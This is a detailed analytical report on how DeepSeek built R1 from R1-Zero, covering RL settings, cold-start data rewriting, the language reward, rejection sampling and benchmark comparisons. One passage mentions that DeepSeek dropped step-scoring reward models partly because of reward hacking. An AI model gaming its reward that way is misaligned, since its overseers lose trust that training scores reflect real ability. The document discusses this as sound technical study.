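| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests (win rate) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero did far better than DeepSeek-V3 in mathematics and science, although both models started from V3-Base. It also beat the finished R1 on the Chinese Olympiad and on GPQA. A single Olympiad has few problems, so the nine-point gap there may not mean much, but nothing in these scores suggests that R1-Zero's reasoning needed correcting. It followed instructions poorly, however, and scored below even V3-Base's 58.6 on IF-Eval. Its 12.2 percent on Aider may also reflect bad formatting more than bad programming, since the test requires code edits in a fixed format.

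DeepSeek writes in the revised preprint that it doubled R1-Zero's maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and that both length and performance jumped "as a result". Doubling the limit was an external modification, but a few pages later DeepSeek writes that the growth in R1-Zero's thinking time was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

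DeepSeek identifies the "aha moment" with a surge in the word "wait", which rose most sharply at about the time DeepSeek raised the limit on response length. The longer limit can't explain the growth before that point, but some of the late surge may have come from letting the model write for longer, especially if responses had been running into the old limit. DeepSeek doesn't report how many did.

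### How many problems did R1-Zero see?

In the revised preprint, DeepSeek writes that 10,400 steps correspond to 1.6 epochs, or passes through the training problems. At 32 problems per step, the run used 332,800 problems, counting repeats. Dividing by 1.6 gives a set of about 208,000 problems. But DeepSeek's table lists only 80,000 reasoning problems, or 88,000 with the extra bug-fixing problems. The run would have lasted about 4.2 epochs with the smaller set, or 3.8 with the larger one.

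The other RL data can't account for the difference. DeepSeek also lists 66,000 general prompts and mentions 12,000 more on harmlessness, but it used these for R1, not R1-Zero. Even with these, the total is only 166,000.

Neither preprint explains the mismatch, nor does the supplement. In the first preprint, DeepSeek wrote only that training took "thousands of RL steps". Several innocent explanations are possible. The most natural seems to be that the problem sets changed between R1-Zero and R1, because the supplement describes the RL data for both models in one place and never gives separate counts. The table may describe the problems DeepSeek used for R1, after it had discarded many from a larger set used for R1-Zero. Alternatively, DeepSeek may have repeated some sets more than others and counted one pass through the mixture, including repeats, as an epoch. Or one of the numbers may be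 wrong.

Anyone trying to repeat the run would need to know whether 80,000 problems are enough or whether to collect 208,000. With 208,000, training would have lasted 1.6 epochs, and the model would have attempted a typical problem about 26 times. With 80,000, it would have lasted 4.2 epochs, with about 67 attempts per problem and more chance to memorize answers.

### Two scores on the same exam

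R1-Zero's reported final AIME 2024 score rose from 71.0 percent in the first preprint to 77.9 percent in the later documents and in the journal's press summary on Nature Asia. The higher score puts R1-Zero slightly ahead of an early version of OpenAI's o1, which scored 74.4 percent, instead of slightly behind it. It also narrows the gap between R1-Zero and R1 from 8.8 points to 1.9, which leaves a much smaller improvement on this exam to attribute to the rest of R1's training.

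DeepSeek doesn't explain this change either. Chance is an unlikely cause, because DeepSeek drew 16 responses to each of the 30 problems for the training curve in the first preprint, which keeps the standard error of the average to about two points at most. The later model may have been better. If the 71.0 percent came from a checkpoint before step 8,200, the longer response limit could account for much of the rise.

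R1-Zero's GPQA score also rose, from 73.3 to 75.8 percent, but its results on MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH), LiveCodeBench and Codeforces are the same in both versions. A different checkpoint would almost certainly have changed at least one of them. The two tests whose scores changed, AIME and GPQA, are also the two for which DeepSeek says in the supplement that it draws 64 responses per question. It draws 16 or fewer for the other three. So it may have rerun only those two, perhaps with a later checkpoint or different settings, and kept the old results for the rest. This is a guess, but it fits the scores better than a full retest does.

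Outsiders with enough hardware can check which figure describes the released model. They can download R1-Zero, give it the 30 problems and draw 64 responses to each, using the temperature of 0.6 and the 32,768-token limit that DeepSeek specifies. That many responses should be enough to distinguish a score of 71 from one of 78. Outsiders can't determine the number of training epochs by testing the finished weights.

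### Grading the link from V3-Base to R1-Zero

The weights of R1-Zero and its starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, are *released*. The training problems are *described with numbers*, but the numbers conflict. Most of the main settings are known, including the learning rate, group size and length limits. The clip ratio, the mixture of problem sets and the share of correct responses at each stage are *undisclosed*.

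DeepSeek hasn't published the 5.3 million responses or the training logs. The released model can't regenerate the responses because it writes in its final style, and almost all of the training text came from earlier versions whose weights only DeepSeek has. The "aha moment" came from one of these versions, so nobody outside the company can check how often it wrote similar passages.

Outsiders have only DeepSeek's word for the most important claim here, that it used no supervised examples before RL. Comparing V3-Base with R1-Zero shows a large change in behavior but not how DeepSeek produced it. If the company had first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand long solutions, both released models could look much as they do now.

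Indirect evidence supports DeepSeek's account. R1-Zero mixes languages and follows instructions poorly, as one would expect of a model that never trained on tidy examples. Other teams have also made RL work directly on base models. One such project, *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, released its code, settings, training data and weights, so outsiders can check far more of that run than of DeepSeek's.

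## The cold-start data: R1-Zero's outputs rewritten by people and models

DeepSeek edited R1-Zero's correct responses before fine-tuning a new copy of V3-Base on them. The first preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* says that R1-Zero's text is often unsuitable for reading because the model mixes languages and leaves out formatting that would help a reader find the answer. After its reasoning, R1-Zero gave only the final answer, without the worked solution a user would expect.

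DeepSeek calls the edited examples cold-start data because they give the next round of RL a better starting point than a raw base model. In January 2025, it hoped to avoid an unstable early phase of RL and to learn whether a few good examples would improve the model's reasoning or speed up its training. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published that September, it instead calls the motive "primarily product-driven", saying that users tend to find reasoning more intuitive and engaging when it reads like a person thinking in the first person.

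The later reason is easier to believe, because DeepSeek gives no measurements of the early instability and R1-Zero completed 10,400 steps of RL without cold-start examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes a stronger claim than DeepSeek, that RL without a cold start produces unstable training and degenerate outputs. R1-Zero did mix languages, but the run still raised its AIME accuracy from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

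### One problem through the process

DeepSeek has not published a finished cold-start example, but the problem from R1-Zero's "aha moment" can serve as a substitute. The task is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2.

DeepSeek collected thousands of reasoning problems and used R1-Zero to generate several responses to each at a temperature of 1.0, higher than the 0.6 it uses for benchmark tests. Responses vary more at the higher temperature, so at least one is more likely to be both correct and readable. The higher temperature also produces more bad responses, but these do little harm because DeepSeek filters them out.

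For mathematics, the filter uses sympy, a free Python library that can check whether two algebraic expressions are equal. One response to the problem might end in (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2 and another in √(a − 3/4) − 1/2. These are equal, but a program that compared only the text would reject one of them. Other rules remove responses that repeat themselves or mix languages. Like R1-Zero's rewards, the filter doesn't check whether the steps leading to the answer are valid.

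Suppose a surviving response contains the passage DeepSeek printed, in which the model squares both sides, gets stuck and writes "Wait, wait. Wait." before starting again. An annotator rewrites the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek wanted the reasoning to begin with understanding the problem, continue in detail with reflection and verification, and stay in the first person. So the annotator might add an opening sentence about what has to be found, and change "let's square both sides" to "I'll square both sides".

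People rewrote only some of the responses this way. DeepSeek put their edited versions into a prompt as examples and had a language model, which it doesn't name, rewrite more responses in the same style. Annotators then checked all of its output. The revised preprint credits two researchers, Zhuoshu Li and Yu Wu, with leading the data labeling for the whole project, but DeepSeek doesn't say how many annotators worked under them. The $294,000 cost estimate covers only GPU rental, so it leaves out the annotators' pay.

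DeepSeek-V3 polished the reasoning and translated it into the language of the question, even though a filter had already removed responses with mixed languages. The filter may have caught only the worst cases, and it may also have missed responses written entirely in English to questions asked in Chinese.

V3 also wrote the worked solution that R1-Zero had left out. DeepSeek published the full prompt for this step. It gave V3 the question and the reasoning, and told it to write a clean, concise solution with the key steps and a boxed answer. V3 was not to add steps missing from the reasoning, try to solve the problem itself or use colloquial language. R1's pattern of chatty reasoning followed by a formal solution closely matches these instructions.

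The order of the edits is less certain than this account suggests. DeepSeek describes the annotators and the unnamed model in one paragraph, and the sampling, the filters and V3's edits in another, which begins with "Specifically". If the paragraphs describe successive stages, V3 could change a text after people had approved it. If they describe the same work, V3 is probably the unnamed model, and people checked the texts last.

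Either way, people shaped the reasoning that Dev1 learned to imitate. DeepSeek's claim that RL removes the need for human-labeled reasoning examples is true of R1-Zero but not of how DeepSeek built R1.

### Test cases and trivial sums

For programming problems, DeepSeek relied on the tests from DeepSeek-V2.5, which cover 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder.

The printed prompt includes a worked example about counting certain substrings (runs of consecutive letters) in words with up to 100,000 letters in total. The example programs generate ordinary random inputs and others meant to make slow solutions time out, such as a long string of one repeated letter. A word of 100,000 letters has about 5 billion substrings, so a solution that examines every one will exceed the time limit even if its logic is correct.

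DeepSeek then checked the tests against solutions that others had already submitted. It used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept sets of tests that exposed the faults in incorrect submissions. The programmers who wrote those submissions, presumably human contestants, therefore also influenced the cold-start data indirectly. DeepSeek doesn't report how many tests it kept per problem, or how often a faulty program still passed.

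For the cold-start data, DeepSeek also had DeepSeek-V3 answer simple questions such as "1 + 1 = ?". The prompt included two short examples to keep the responses concise. In one, the reasoning begins "I need to add the numbers 5 and 4" and reaches 9 in two more sentences, without reconsidering any step. R1-Zero was therefore not the only source of reasoning in that data.

DeepSeek presumably wanted to teach the model not to deliberate over easy questions. If so, it had limited success. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) includes R1's response to a grade-school problem about the total number of bolts of fiber in a robe that takes two bolts of blue and half as much white. R1 gets the correct answer, 3, almost at once, then reconsiders the meaning of "half that much" several times before settling on 3 again. DeepSeek lists overthinking on simple questions among R1's limitations.

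### What the first preprint left open

The first preprint says DeepSeek "explored" using long worked examples, asking models directly for detailed answers with reflection and verification, collecting readable R1-Zero outputs, and having annotators refine the results. It doesn't identify the models DeepSeek prompted.

The later account again includes R1-Zero's outputs and the annotators, but not the direct requests for reflection. DeepSeek still used examples to have responses rewritten, but it describes using them to get new reasoning only for the trivial sums, and those examples are short, not long. DeepSeek may have tried the missing methods and dropped them, or used them and left them out of the description. If the cold-start data did include answers written on request, some of the reflection in it was there because DeepSeek had asked for it. A later section discusses the suspicion that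 other companies' models supplied some of the examples.

The size of the set is also uncertain. DeepSeek writes of "thousands" of cold-start examples in both preprints, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide* repeat this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* adds that DeepSeek kept the set small to avoid constraining the reasoning style the model would later develop through RL. DeepSeek doesn't give this reason in its description of the data, and it treats the small size as a drawback when it discusses Dev1's scores.

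Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still updating in September 2026, instead gives the size as "100K+" reasoning samples from R1-Zero. The difference would matter to anyone repeating the step, because with DeepSeek's batch size of 128 and two to three passes through the data, 5,000 examples would give roughly 80 to 120 weight updates, and 100,000 would give about 1,600 to 2,300.

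Without a source for Lambert's larger number, "thousands" is the better figure, since DeepSeek uses the word in the preprints for the examples themselves. Lambert's number would be possible if "thousands" referred only to the problems and DeepSeek had kept 20 responses to each of 5,000 of them.

DeepSeek's own use of the term "cold start data" adds to the confusion. For one experiment in the supplement, it writes that the student model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B "uses the same cold start data as DeepSeek-R1", but in its list of training settings, it says it trained that student on the set of 800,000 examples. Either DeepSeek made an unreleased version of the student for the experiment, or it used "cold start data" to mean the larger set.

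### What Dev1 gained and lost

DeepSeek never released Dev1, but it published the model's scores in the revised preprint.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (percent) | 77.9 | 59.0 |
| Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad 2024 (percent) | 88.1 | 58.0 |
| MATH-500 (percent) | 95.9 | 94.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (percent) | 75.8 | 66.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming contests (percent) | 50.0 | 57.5 |
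| Aider-Polyglot, editing existing code (percent) | 12.2 | 6.7 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions (percent) | 30.3 | 17.8 |
| IF-Eval, following exact instructions (percent) | 46.6 | 71.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests (win rate) | 24.7 | 50.1 |

Dev1 was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions and answering open-ended requests, even though DeepSeek describes the cold-start data as reasoning problems. Dev1 may have learned part of this from DeepSeek-V3, which wrote or edited much of the text and scores 86.1 on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following.

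The losses are largest in the harder mathematics. Dev1 lost less than two points on MATH-500, but 19 on the AIME and 30 on the Chinese Olympiad. DeepSeek blames the limited size of the cold-start set. That is plausible, since Dev3, which started from the same base model but trained on about 800,000 examples, reached 78.1 percent on the AIME without any further RL. But the editing could also have done damage, because making a long, messy argument easier to read may remove the detours that solve hard problems. DeepSeek concedes that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors".

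DeepSeek could distinguish between these explanations by fine-tuning one copy of V3-Base on the edited responses and another on the unedited versions, but it reports no such comparison. Its explanation also doesn't account for the better LiveCodeBench score or the much worse SimpleQA score.

R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during RL. Dev1 started from the same weights and still made about 70 percent of that gain, reaching 59.0 percent, by imitating what were probably a few thousand examples. The examples can't have contained everything R1-Zero had learned. They may mostly have taught V3-Base to reason at length and check its work, using knowledge it already had from pretraining. But a large part of R1-Zero's advantage passed to another model through text alone, even after people and other models had rewritten that text.

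In the first preprint, DeepSeek claimed that designing the data with human priors gave "better performance against DeepSeek-R1-Zero". That isn't true of Dev1's mathematics. Dev2, the checkpoint after the next round of RL, scored 74.0 percent on the AIME, above the 71.0 that DeepSeek first reported for R1-Zero but below the later figure of 77.9. Dev2 was clearly ahead of R1-Zero in programming and clearly behind on the Chinese Olympiad, so the claim holds for only some tasks.

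### The origin of R1's "I" and "wait"

R1 often sounds like a person thinking aloud. In the robe problem, it opens with "Okay, so I've got this math problem here" and then writes, "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems". DeepSeek attributes R1's vivid reasoning mainly to its own "engineered heuristics", though many readers have taken such phrases as signs that the model developed something by itself.

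The record supports DeepSeek's account of why R1 uses the first person. The company asked for it in the cold-start examples, had annotators write in a conversational style, and used "I" even in the examples for trivial sums. R1-Zero, which was not trained on these examples, more often wrote "we" or used no first-person pronoun. It sometimes used "I", as in the phrase "an aha moment I can flag here" from the "aha moment" passage, which no annotator had edited. DeepSeek's editing therefore made an occasional usage common, and the frequency of "I" in R1's reasoning is not evidence that the model has acquired a sense of itself. R1's remark about its confidence also need not reflect an estimate of its chances, since people say similar things when thinking aloud.

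The word "wait" has a more mixed origin. R1-Zero was already using it heavily by the end of its training, before annotators rewrote anything, and may have learned to do so from V3-Base's pretraining text. But DeepSeek preferred cold-start reasoning that included reflection and verification, and annotators could keep, add or delete a "wait" as they rewrote. R1's use of the word therefore can't show how often a model trained by RL alone would stop to reconsider. R1-Zero is better for studying that, since its training had no such editing.

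DeepSeek may also have designed the overall structure of R1's reasoning. Marjanović and colleagues gave GPT-4o human-annotated examples and had it label the parts of 400 of R1's reasoning texts. They found that R1 consistently defines the problem, works toward an interim answer, reconsiders it one or more times and then commits to a final one. DeepSeek had asked for nearly the same sequence in the cold-start data, with understanding first, then detailed reasoning with reflection and verification. The match doesn't prove a connection, because this is a sensible way to solve almost any problem. But the researchers warned that R1's human-like patterns may owe a lot to data curation and fine-tuning, and DeepSeek acknowledged this in the supplement five months later.

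DeepSeek publishes no pronoun counts for R1-Zero or R1. Outsiders can check its claim about "we" and "I" by giving both models the same problems and counting the pronouns in their answers, but they could not work out how much of the difference came from the annotators, the unnamed model or V3.

### Repeating the step without the data

The cold-start set, its exact size and the share from each source are *undisclosed*. DeepSeek also doesn't say which model did the rewriting, what instructions it gave the annotators, or how many responses it sampled and rejected. R1-Zero and V3-Base are *released*, and the fine-tuning settings, the number of programming problems and Dev1's scores are *described with numbers*. Outsiders can use the printed prompts for the summaries, the test cases and the trivial sums unchanged.

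That is enough for another team to imitate the step. The team could sample R1-Zero on its own problems, filter the responses with sympy, hire annotators, and have V3 write the solutions with DeepSeek's prompt. If the resulting model scored near 59 percent on the AIME and 72 on IF-Eval, this would show that DeepSeek's recipe can work, but not that DeepSeek followed it, because a different mixture of examples might lead to similar scores.

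The team could not recover the original examples from R1-Zero, even with DeepSeek's list of problems. At a temperature of 1.0, the model samples each token at random, and a long response contains thousands of tokens. If each token had a 90 percent chance of coming up again, the chance of reproducing a 1,000-token response would be less than one in 10^45. Even an exact copy would be the raw text, without the annotators' changes.

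*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* summarizes a published critique that calls for mandatory structured data documentation and independent auditing. Documentation alone could establish the size of the cold-start set and which model did the rewriting. Finding out what the annotators changed would require the texts from before and after their edits. A few hundred pairs would probably be enough to show how many of R1's "I"s and "wait"s people had added.

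## The 600,000 reasoning samples and the restart from the base model

Dev1 wrote readable reasoning but was far worse than R1-Zero at hard mathematics. DeepSeek recovered much of the loss with another round of RL, which produced Dev2. It then had Dev2 answer a large collection of problems, kept about 600,000 correct responses, and used them to restart training from V3-Base.

### From Dev1 to Dev2

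According to the revised preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, this stage used the same batch sizes and rule-based accuracy reward as R1-Zero's training. The response limit was 32,768 tokens throughout, whereas DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit late in its run.

The main addition is a reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek noticed that the chain of thought often mixed languages during this stage, especially when the prompts came in several languages. It therefore scored each response with

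language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

and added the result to the accuracy reward. If 900 of the 1,000 words in the reasoning about an English problem are English, the language reward is 0.9. With a correct answer, the response scores 1.9. A wrong answer with reasoning entirely in English scores 1. DeepSeek doesn't explain how it counts formulas, or words in Chinese, which has no spaces between them.

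Accuracy seems to dominate in this sum, but GRPO can greatly amplify the language reward. Suppose all 16 responses to a problem are correct, so they all get the same accuracy reward. If eight have a language reward of 1 and eight have 0.9, the mean is 0.95, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If the second eight had 0.99 instead, the advantages would be the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. On easy problems, even a few words in the wrong language could therefore determine the whole update.

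### What the language reward cost

DeepSeek tested this reward by training one of the small students, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for about 5,000 steps with and without it. The student mixed languages more and more without the reward, but its language consistency stayed stable when the reward was included. AIME accuracy was about the same in both runs, and the LiveCodeBench score was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the lower score because people prefer readable reasoning.

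The experiment is good evidence that the reward stops language mixing, but weak evidence about how much it hurt Dev2's performance. The student has about a hundredth of Dev2's parameters and started from Alibaba's weights. DeepSeek shows the results only as charts and doesn't mention repeating the runs, so the small loss in coding could be due to chance. DeepSeek's list of settings indicates that it trained this student on the 800,000 examples, most of which Dev2 generated. If so, the experiment came after Dev2 and could not have informed the decision to use the reward for Dev2.

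### How long the stage lasted

In the first preprint, DeepSeek wrote that it continued this stage until the model converged on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek doesn't give the number of steps, although it gives 10,400 for R1-Zero and 1,700 for the final RL stage.

The number of training steps before R1's final stage can be roughly capped using the GPU-hours in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. R1-Zero's run used 101,000 GPU-hours, or about 9.7 per step. At that rate, the 41,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek lists for R1 would cover about 4,200 steps. Subtracting the final stage's 1,700 steps leaves a ceiling of about 2,500 for the earlier training.

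This assumes that every step took as many GPU-hours as an average R1-Zero step. The steps probably took more, because Dev1 wrote long responses from the start, while R1-Zero's early responses were short. The 41,000 GPU-hours may also include the SFT runs. At the speed of V3-Base's pretraining, two to three passes through the 800,000 examples would take 1,600 to 2,300 GPU-hours, about as many as 200 RL steps. But DeepSeek also gives R1's training time as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", and four full days would be 96 hours, which would raise the ceiling to about 3,400 steps.

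Even the higher figure is only a third of R1-Zero's run. At 32 problems per step, 2,500 steps would cover 80,000 problems, the same number of reasoning problems as in DeepSeek's table of RL data. The stage may have been a single pass through that set, but the estimate is too rough to be sure.

### Drawing responses and discarding most of the errors

DeepSeek then stopped training Dev2 and used it only for rejection sampling. If π(y | x) is the probability that Dev2 gives response y to problem x, the kept responses have the distribution

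q(y | x) = π(y | x) · a(x, y) / Z(x)

Here a(x, y) is 1 if the response passes every check and 0 otherwise, and Z(x) is the chance that a single response passes. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities of the accepted responses add up to 1.

Suppose Dev2 solves a problem by algebra in 15 percent of its responses and by trial and error in 10 percent, and gets it wrong in the other 75 percent. Then Z is 0.25, and about 60 percent of the kept responses use algebra and 40 percent use trial and error. The filter removes the wrong answers but doesn't change the ratio between the two methods. It also can't add a method that Dev2 never used.

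The number of responses sampled per problem affects which problems get into the training set. DeepSeek doesn't give this number, but it could be eight, for example. If Dev2 solves a problem 25 percent of the time, the chance of at least one correct response in eight is 1 − 0.75^8, or 0.90. If it solves the problem 2 percent of the time, the chance is 1 − 0.98^8, or 0.15, so about 85 percent of problems that hard would be missing from the set.

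Easy problems would also appear more often. With eight responses per problem, a problem Dev2 solves 90 percent of the time gives 7.2 correct responses on average, one it solves 25 percent of the time gives 2, and one it solves 2 percent of the time gives 0.16. DeepSeek may have limited the number of responses per problem or started with harder problems, but it doesn't mention either.

The lengths of the examples suggest that many of the problems were fairly easy. The mathematics examples average 6,094 tokens. When DeepSeek tested the finished R1 on 366 competition problems from 2024, it averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning, with fewer than 7,000 on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. R1 had further training after this point, so the comparison is rough.

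The compute DeepSeek reports puts a loose limit on how many responses it discarded. It reports 5,000 GPU-hours for creating the SFT data, or about 29 GPU-seconds for each reasoning example in the final set. That time also had to cover the discarded responses, the cold-start sampling, and everything DeepSeek-V3 wrote or judged. R1-Zero's RL run used about 69 GPU-seconds per response, including training. Generating text in bulk takes less compute than RL, but DeepSeek probably didn't discard dozens of long responses for each one it kept.

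### DeepSeek-V3 as a judge

DeepSeek could grade answers to many problems with the same kind of rules it used in RL, but it also wanted to include problems that rules can't grade. For example, if the reference answer to a physics question is "the current halves" and Dev2 answers "it falls to 50 percent of its original value", a program that compares the text would reject a correct answer. For some of these problems, DeepSeek gave both answers to DeepSeek-V3 and used it to check whether they agreed.

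In the example prompt in the supplement, V3 has to write an analysis and then label the answer "correct" or "incorrect". A correct answer must agree with the reference in "both reasoning process and final conclusion" and have no errors or omissions. An incorrect one contains major errors or misses the point of the question. An answer with one small error fits neither definition, and the prompt doesn't specify how to label it.

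The instructions are stricter than the rules because they also cover the reasoning, but their effect depends on the reference. If the reference is just "12", it contains no reasoning for V3 to compare with Dev2's. If it is a full textbook solution, V3 might reject a valid solution that uses another method. It is unclear whether V3 was given Dev2's whole chain of thought or only the solution after it.

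V3 is much worse at mathematics than Dev2, scoring 39.2 percent on AIME 2024 against Dev2's 74.0. This may not matter much, since comparing an answer with a reference is easier than finding the answer. DeepSeek reports that a language model given a reference answer is a robust check, particularly when the answer is a phrase or a single sentence, but it doesn't publish an error rate.

Even a small error rate would matter on hard problems. Suppose V3 accepts 95 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. If half of Dev2's answers to a problem are right, 5 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. If only a tenth are right, about a third of the accepted answers are wrong, because V3 is judging many more wrong answers than right ones.

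### Removing text that was hard to read

DeepSeek also removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, because Dev2's output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". Dev2 evidently still mixed languages sometimes, despite the language reward.

DeepSeek seems to have applied the rule about code blocks to formatting, not to code as such. In one of the printed training examples, the task is to write a small Python class that stores words and their definitions. The reasoning includes several lines of Python as plain text, and only the solution after it puts the code in a formatted block.

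These filters also removed correct answers. If Dev2 switched languages or wrote long paragraphs more often on hard problems, the filters would have made the set even easier, but DeepSeek doesn't report how many responses it removed or which problems they came from.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

Like R1-Zero's rewards, these checks can accept lucky guesses. Suppose Dev2 reasons soundly about a four-option question in 20 percent of its responses and guesses in the rest. A quarter of the guesses are right, which is another 20 percent of all responses. Half of the accepted responses then contain reasoning that doesn't support the answer.

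This is a bigger problem for rejection sampling than for RL. In RL, failed guesses get negative advantages, so training makes guessing less likely overall whenever sound reasoning does better. Rejection sampling discards the failed guesses, so the only guesses Dev3 trained on were the lucky ones.

Blind guessing probably did little damage in R1's case. Most of the examples are programming tasks or mathematics problems without answer options, and a blind guess almost never passes on either. Science makes up only about 1 percent of the text.

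Smaller gaps in the reasoning are harder to rule out. In the printed mathematics example about a sum of square roots, the model finds the point where the derivatives are zero and assumes that the sum is smallest there. The assumption is correct because each term is convex (its graph curves upward), but the model never checks this. The final answer would have passed anyway. The problem comes from the 1991 AIME, so V3-Base may also have seen the answer in its pretraining text. DeepSeek describes filtering that text for test questions, but doesn't describe filtering it for problems later used in training.

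A model that scores individual reasoning steps might catch some of these gaps. DeepSeek gave up on using such models in RL partly because of reward hacking, but that is less of a risk here because Dev2's weights didn't change in response to the checks. DeepSeek also found that these models are good at ranking several responses to the same problem, which is close to what this task needs. DeepSeek doesn't report using one for the 600,000 examples.

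### What the set contains

DeepSeek gives the number and average length of the examples in each subject. The token totals and both sets of percentages below are calculations from those figures.

| Subject | Examples | Share of examples | Average tokens | Total tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49.1% | 6,094 | 2.41 billion | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26.2% | 7,436 | 1.57 billion | 36.4% |
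| Science (STEM) | 10,124 | 1.3% | 4,929 | 0.05 billion | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1.3% | 2,739 | 0.03 billion | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 22.1% | 1,420 | 0.25 billion | 5.9% |
| All | 804,745 | 100% | 5,355 | 4.31 billion | 100% |

The general examples, which come from DeepSeek-V3, make up more than a fifth of the set but only about 6 percent of its tokens. Because SFT computes its loss on each token, the share of tokens is probably the better guide to what Dev3 learned from. But DeepSeek doesn't say whether it gave long and short examples equal weight.

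The table doesn't quite match DeepSeek's round figures of 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. The four reasoning subjects add up to 626,933, and the general row has only 177,812. The most likely explanation is that some of the code examples belong to the 200,000. DeepSeek says the non-reasoning data includes program repair and web development, which it could easily have counted under code. Moving about 27,000 examples out of code would give totals of about 600,000 and 205,000.

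The average number of turns per example gives this explanation some support. Mathematics, science and logic average 1.0, as expected for single problems with single answers. Code and general examples both average 1.1, so at least some code examples have more than one turn. If the explanation is right, Dev2 generated slightly less of the text than the table suggests.

DeepSeek doesn't say how many different problems the examples cover. If all the mathematics examples came from the 26,000 problems in its RL set, each problem would appear about 15 times. DeepSeek writes that it collected a "large set of reasoning prompts" and added problems that rules couldn't grade, so many of the problems were probably not in the RL set. For science and logic, the fine-tuning set has fewer examples than the RL set has problems, so DeepSeek either sampled only some of those problems or discarded most of the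 responses. Anyone rebuilding the set would need to know whether to look for 25,000 mathematics problems or 400,000.

### Starting again from V3-Base

DeepSeek trained V3-Base on the merged set, rather than continuing to train Dev2, and called the result Dev3. It gives the number of epochs as two in the first preprint and two to three in the supplement. With a batch size of 128, that is between 12,600 and 18,900 weight updates, more than in R1-Zero's whole RL run. Counting repeats, the training text came to 8.6 to 12.9 billion tokens, less than 0.1 percent of the amount used to pretrain V3-Base.

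DeepSeek doesn't explain why it started over. One possible reason is that Dev2 had just gone through thousands of updates on reasoning problems alone, while a fresh copy of V3-Base could learn reasoning and general tasks together. Another is that a restart removes unwanted habits, as long as the filters have kept those habits out of the training text. STaR also returns to the original model in each round, to avoid overfitting.

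Restarting from the base model loses anything Dev2 learned but didn't show in the kept responses. This may explain why the score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 28.2 percent for Dev2 to 24.9 percent for Dev3. The reasoning examples are mostly mathematics and code, so they gave Dev3 little chance to learn whatever had made Dev2 better at recalling facts.

### Dev2 and Dev3 compared with R1-Zero and R1

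These scores come from the revised preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, except for those on hard LiveCodeBench problems, which come from the Nature supplement.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (percent) | 77.9 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad 2024 (percent) | 88.1 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (percent) | 75.8 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
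| LiveCodeBench, programming contests (percent) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard problems only (percent) | 17.1 | 30.4 | 33.2 | 34.4 |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing existing code (percent) | 12.2 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions (percent) | 30.3 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval, following exact instructions (percent) | 46.6 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests (win rate) | 24.7 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

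The first RL stage mainly improved reasoning. Dev2 scored 15 points higher than Dev1 on the AIME and 16 higher on the Chinese Olympiad, but scored almost the same on IF-Eval.

Dev3 was not itself trained with RL, yet it scored within two points of the finished R1 on all the mathematics, science and programming-contest tests in the table. A model trained only to imitate text therefore had nearly all of R1's ability on these tests. That ability came from RL on R1-Zero and Dev2, whose weights are not part of R1.

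Dev3 beat Dev2 on the AIME, although it learned to reason from Dev2's responses. The filter may explain this, because it meant that Dev3 trained mostly on Dev2's correct answers. The wider range of problems may also have helped. But the gain is little more than one problem on a 30-problem exam.

The programming scores are some evidence that the training set was not filled with easy problems. Dev3 scored higher than Dev2 on the hard LiveCodeBench problems and about the same on the medium ones (81.4, down from 81.8). If rejection sampling had left too few hard problems in the set, the scores on hard problems should have dropped the most.

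The largest difference between the two models is on Aider, where the score rose from 25.6 to 44.8. DeepSeek credits the general and software-engineering examples for the increase. This is consistent with those examples coming from DeepSeek-V3, which scores 49.6 on the same test.

R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese Olympiad and GPQA. The scores fell at Dev1, and each later stage recovered only part of the loss. The cold-start rewriting, the shorter RL stage, the smaller maximum response length, and the language reward may all have contributed. DeepSeek reports no experiment on these models that would separate their effects.

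### Grading the link from Dev1 to Dev3

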